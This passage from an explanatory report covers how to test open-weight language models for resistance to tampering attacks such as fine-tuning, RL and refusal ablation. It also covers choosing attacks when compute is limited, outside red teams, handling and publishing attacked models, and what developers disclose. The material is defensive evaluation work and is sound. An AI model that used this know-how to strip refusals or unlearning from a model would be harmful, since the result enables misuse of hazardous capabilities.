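### What to drop when compute is short

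Few testers can run long searches for every attack. Some attacks may be redundant, and Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They ran eleven attacks on each of 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been through unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget a subject, in this case hazardous biology. Five of the attacks used only prompts, and the other six disturbed the model's internal representations, pruned its weights or fine-tuned it.

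Che and colleagues recorded how far each of eleven attacks raised the accuracy of each of 65 models on biosecurity questions. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few combined scores that can reproduce most of the variation in the results. Three such scores accounted for 89% of the variation, more than would be expected if every attack exploited a different weakness. In a parallel experiment on jailbreaking, three scores accounted for 96%, but that experiment used only nine models, which is very few for this kind of analysis.

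Attacks of similar design mostly gave similar results, so a model's resistance to one attack is a fairly good guide to its resistance to others like it, and a tester can drop near-duplicates. Harmful fine-tuning attacks were an exception. Their results varied considerably, so it is risky to run only full fine-tuning or only LoRA.

Prompt attacks are easier to leave out of the test suite when the model has open weights. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The tampering attacks also needed less computation than the leading prompt attacks.

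Three attacks may still not be enough, because the 89% describes the general pattern across models, and a defence's failure can contribute very little to that pattern. Suppose 64 models each do about as well against SFT as against ablation, while one resists SFT and collapses under ablation. That one model hardly changes the total variation, but a tester needs to find failures like it.

The eleven attacks also included neither RL nor refusal ablation, so the study can't show whether SFT results predict results for either. All 65 models came from the same base model, and 64 were checkpoints saved while the team applied eight unlearning methods, so they were far from independent. Tests of particular defences have found that protection varies widely between attacks. SEAM was built to resist SFT but gave little protection from ablation, and INSEP resisted ablation but not SFT.

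The tester should therefore keep at least one attack from each of SFT, RL and ablation, and save compute elsewhere. Che and colleagues provide some support for this variety. They used the results of a few other attacks to predict how well the strongest prompt attack would work on each model. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 using prompt attacks alone and 0.83 when they could also use tampering attacks. The best sets of predictors usually mixed several types of attack.

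Testers can save effort by using a single harm benchmark during the search and several for the final candidates. When Hossain and colleagues compared increases in StrongREJECT scores with increases on three other safety benchmarks, the correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.71. These correlations are high enough for one benchmark to guide the search, but too low for the final result to depend on it alone.

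Starting with the attack that needs the least compute can save even more. If ablation alone pushes the model well past the threshold, the claim has already failed, and a developer who only wanted to know whether the defence works can stop there. Someone who needs the worst case, perhaps to decide whether to release the model, still has to run the other attacks.

A tester who has to shorten the suite should cut the undefended control and the utility test last. The tester needs the control to tell a strong defence from a weak attack. In the invented example, the 78% from aggressive SFT would have become the headline result if there had been no utility test.

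### The objection that full testing is unaffordable

Casper and colleagues say exhaustive testing would take too much compute. Even one fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, learning rate, length and training algorithm, and nobody yet knows in general which variations a test needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also says it is unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering. One objection is that if journals and regulators demanded the full suite, small research groups could no longer publish defences, and only large companies could afford to make claims.

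The objection is right about exhaustive testing, but an honest claim doesn't require it. Many research groups have the resources to run a broad test of a small model. Feng and colleagues' RL attacks each took under an hour on two GPUs. At that speed, 40 trials on a defended model and 40 on its control would take at most 80 hours, or a little over three days. Ablation would add little time.

Larger models need much more compute per run, but a reduced search can still reveal a failure. Hossain and colleagues used only 30 trials per attack when they broke the refusals of their two largest models. Establishing a pass takes more compute, because a pass is only as convincing as the search behind it. A group that can't run a long search can make a narrower claim, such as resistance to one type of SFT with a stated number of steps and trials.

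If an attack costs tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues suggest it may, a company that spent millions training the model can afford to try many versions of the attack. But thousands of people can attack an open-weight model after release, and together they may try a far wider range of attacks than any tester, so a defence that passes even well-funded tests may still be broken later.

### Outside red teams

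A defence's designers are poorly placed to find the attack that breaks it, because they already know which attacks it handles and have reasons to stop searching once it looks strong. The outside tests of RepNoise and TAR showed how much another team can find.

To build some independence into their study, Che and colleagues also had team members affiliated with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, run a proprietary prompt attack that the other researchers could not see. The results were less clear-cut than those for the other attacks. Tampering attacks predicted the hidden attack's success less well, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. Keeping an attack secret from a test's designers takes little effort and helps check whether the test's conclusions hold beyond the attacks they know about.

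An outside team testing a defence should get the weights, the control model and a full description of the method, since a real attacker may have all of these after release. The UK AI Security Institute notes that auditors can't assess the risks of modifying a model by testing only its inputs and outputs, and that full access allows more rigorous estimates of worst-case harm. The team also needs permission to publish an unfavourable result.

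Legal risk can hinder testing. According to Casper and colleagues, some major open-weight developers don't consistently offer researchers a legal safe harbour, and some impose legal terms or technical obstacles that make good-faith safety testing harder. A developer could easily reduce the legal risk by promising in writing not to take legal action against such researchers.

### Handling attacked models

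A successful test produces a model that answers harmful requests competently. As Tse and colleagues point out, whoever makes such a model can pass it on to many users. Another uncensored copy of a small, old model adds little danger when thousands are already online, but the first one made from a new frontier model could add a great deal.

For a capable model, the tester should keep attacked weights on access-controlled machines, turn off automatic checkpoint uploads, and record who can use each copy. An attacked model that can use tools should have no access to the internet or live systems unless the test requires it and the team has approved it separately. Once the evaluation and any checks are complete, the team can delete the attacked weights and keep the records needed to recreate them.

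To limit harmful outputs, the tester can often develop an attack on harmless stand-ins, such as a model trained to refuse maths questions, and use dangerous prompts only for the final measurement. If people have to read answers to check the judge, a small random sample may be enough for most subjects. Answers on subjects such as biological weapons should be read by specialists with permission to handle the material.

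### What to publish and what to withhold

Readers can judge a result even if they can't repeat the attack exactly. They need to know the claim, the type of attack, the access and budget, the number of trials and seeds, the judge and its error rates, and the scores for both the defended model and the control. They also need to see the failed attacks, because the successful ones alone don't show how hard the tester had to search.

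The tester should normally withhold attacked weights, harmful answers, and any dangerous prompts or scoring rules that aren't already public. It is harder to decide whether to publish the exact settings of a new attack, because they help other researchers check the result but also save attackers the work of finding them. A reasonable compromise is to describe the attack in general terms and share the details with the developer and vetted researchers. There is much less reason for secrecy when the attack uses a well-known public tool such as Heretic.

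Advance warning to the developer is most useful before release. A developer of ordinary software can patch the product after a warning, but nobody can recall open weights that people have already downloaded. A warning after release may still help the developer improve the next version and correct a claim about the current one.

Sharing defended models is usually safer than sharing attacked ones. Che and colleagues released 64 of their models that had been through unlearning, so other teams can try new attacks on the same targets without distributing attacked copies.

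### What developers report

Developers of open-weight models publish very little about tampering. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards for the most downloaded 2025 model family from each of ten organisations (as of October 2025), including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported any tampering tests. None of the ten mentioned training for tamper resistance, although six included at least a sentence or two about selecting data for safety.

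Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did nothing. Developers may have run tests without publishing them, or may not have found methods they considered good enough. But outsiders can't tell these cases apart. Without common tests, developers may also be tempted to add safeguards that only look good in an evaluation.

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company tested its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran its own safety evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and carried out a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case capabilities. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

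Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* describes outside testing that covered general misuse, vulnerable users, weapons and cybersecurity, and loss of control. The testers weren't assigned tamper resistance. The company also tested versions of the model with refusals suppressed to estimate what it could do without its safeguards. Like OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, these tests measure a model's capabilities on the assumption that its refusals are gone.

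That is a sensible choice for a model with only ordinary refusal training, because the developer can assume that attackers will remove the refusals, and the important question is what they would gain. A developer who says that a defence makes release safer also has to test the defence, because that argument depends on the refusals surviving attack.

The Chinese company Z.AI illustrates how expectations have changed. Its GLM-4.5 was one of the ten model families in the survey, and the GLM-4.5 report mentioned none of the safeguards that Casper and colleagues looked for. In the November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues, Z.AI and the social enterprise Concordia AI called for developers to simulate tampering attacks and allow full-access audits before release. They also described how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely through a hosted service,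 and finally as open weights once the safety evaluations were complete. They didn't say whether those evaluations included tampering.

Pressure for more disclosure is also coming from outside the industry. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, criticises developers for measuring safety privately, against standards they set themselves, with no obligation to publish the results. It calls for tests of resistance to abliteration before any open release. Ablation is among the attacks in the suite that need the fewest resources, so developers would struggle to justify omitting it on those grounds.
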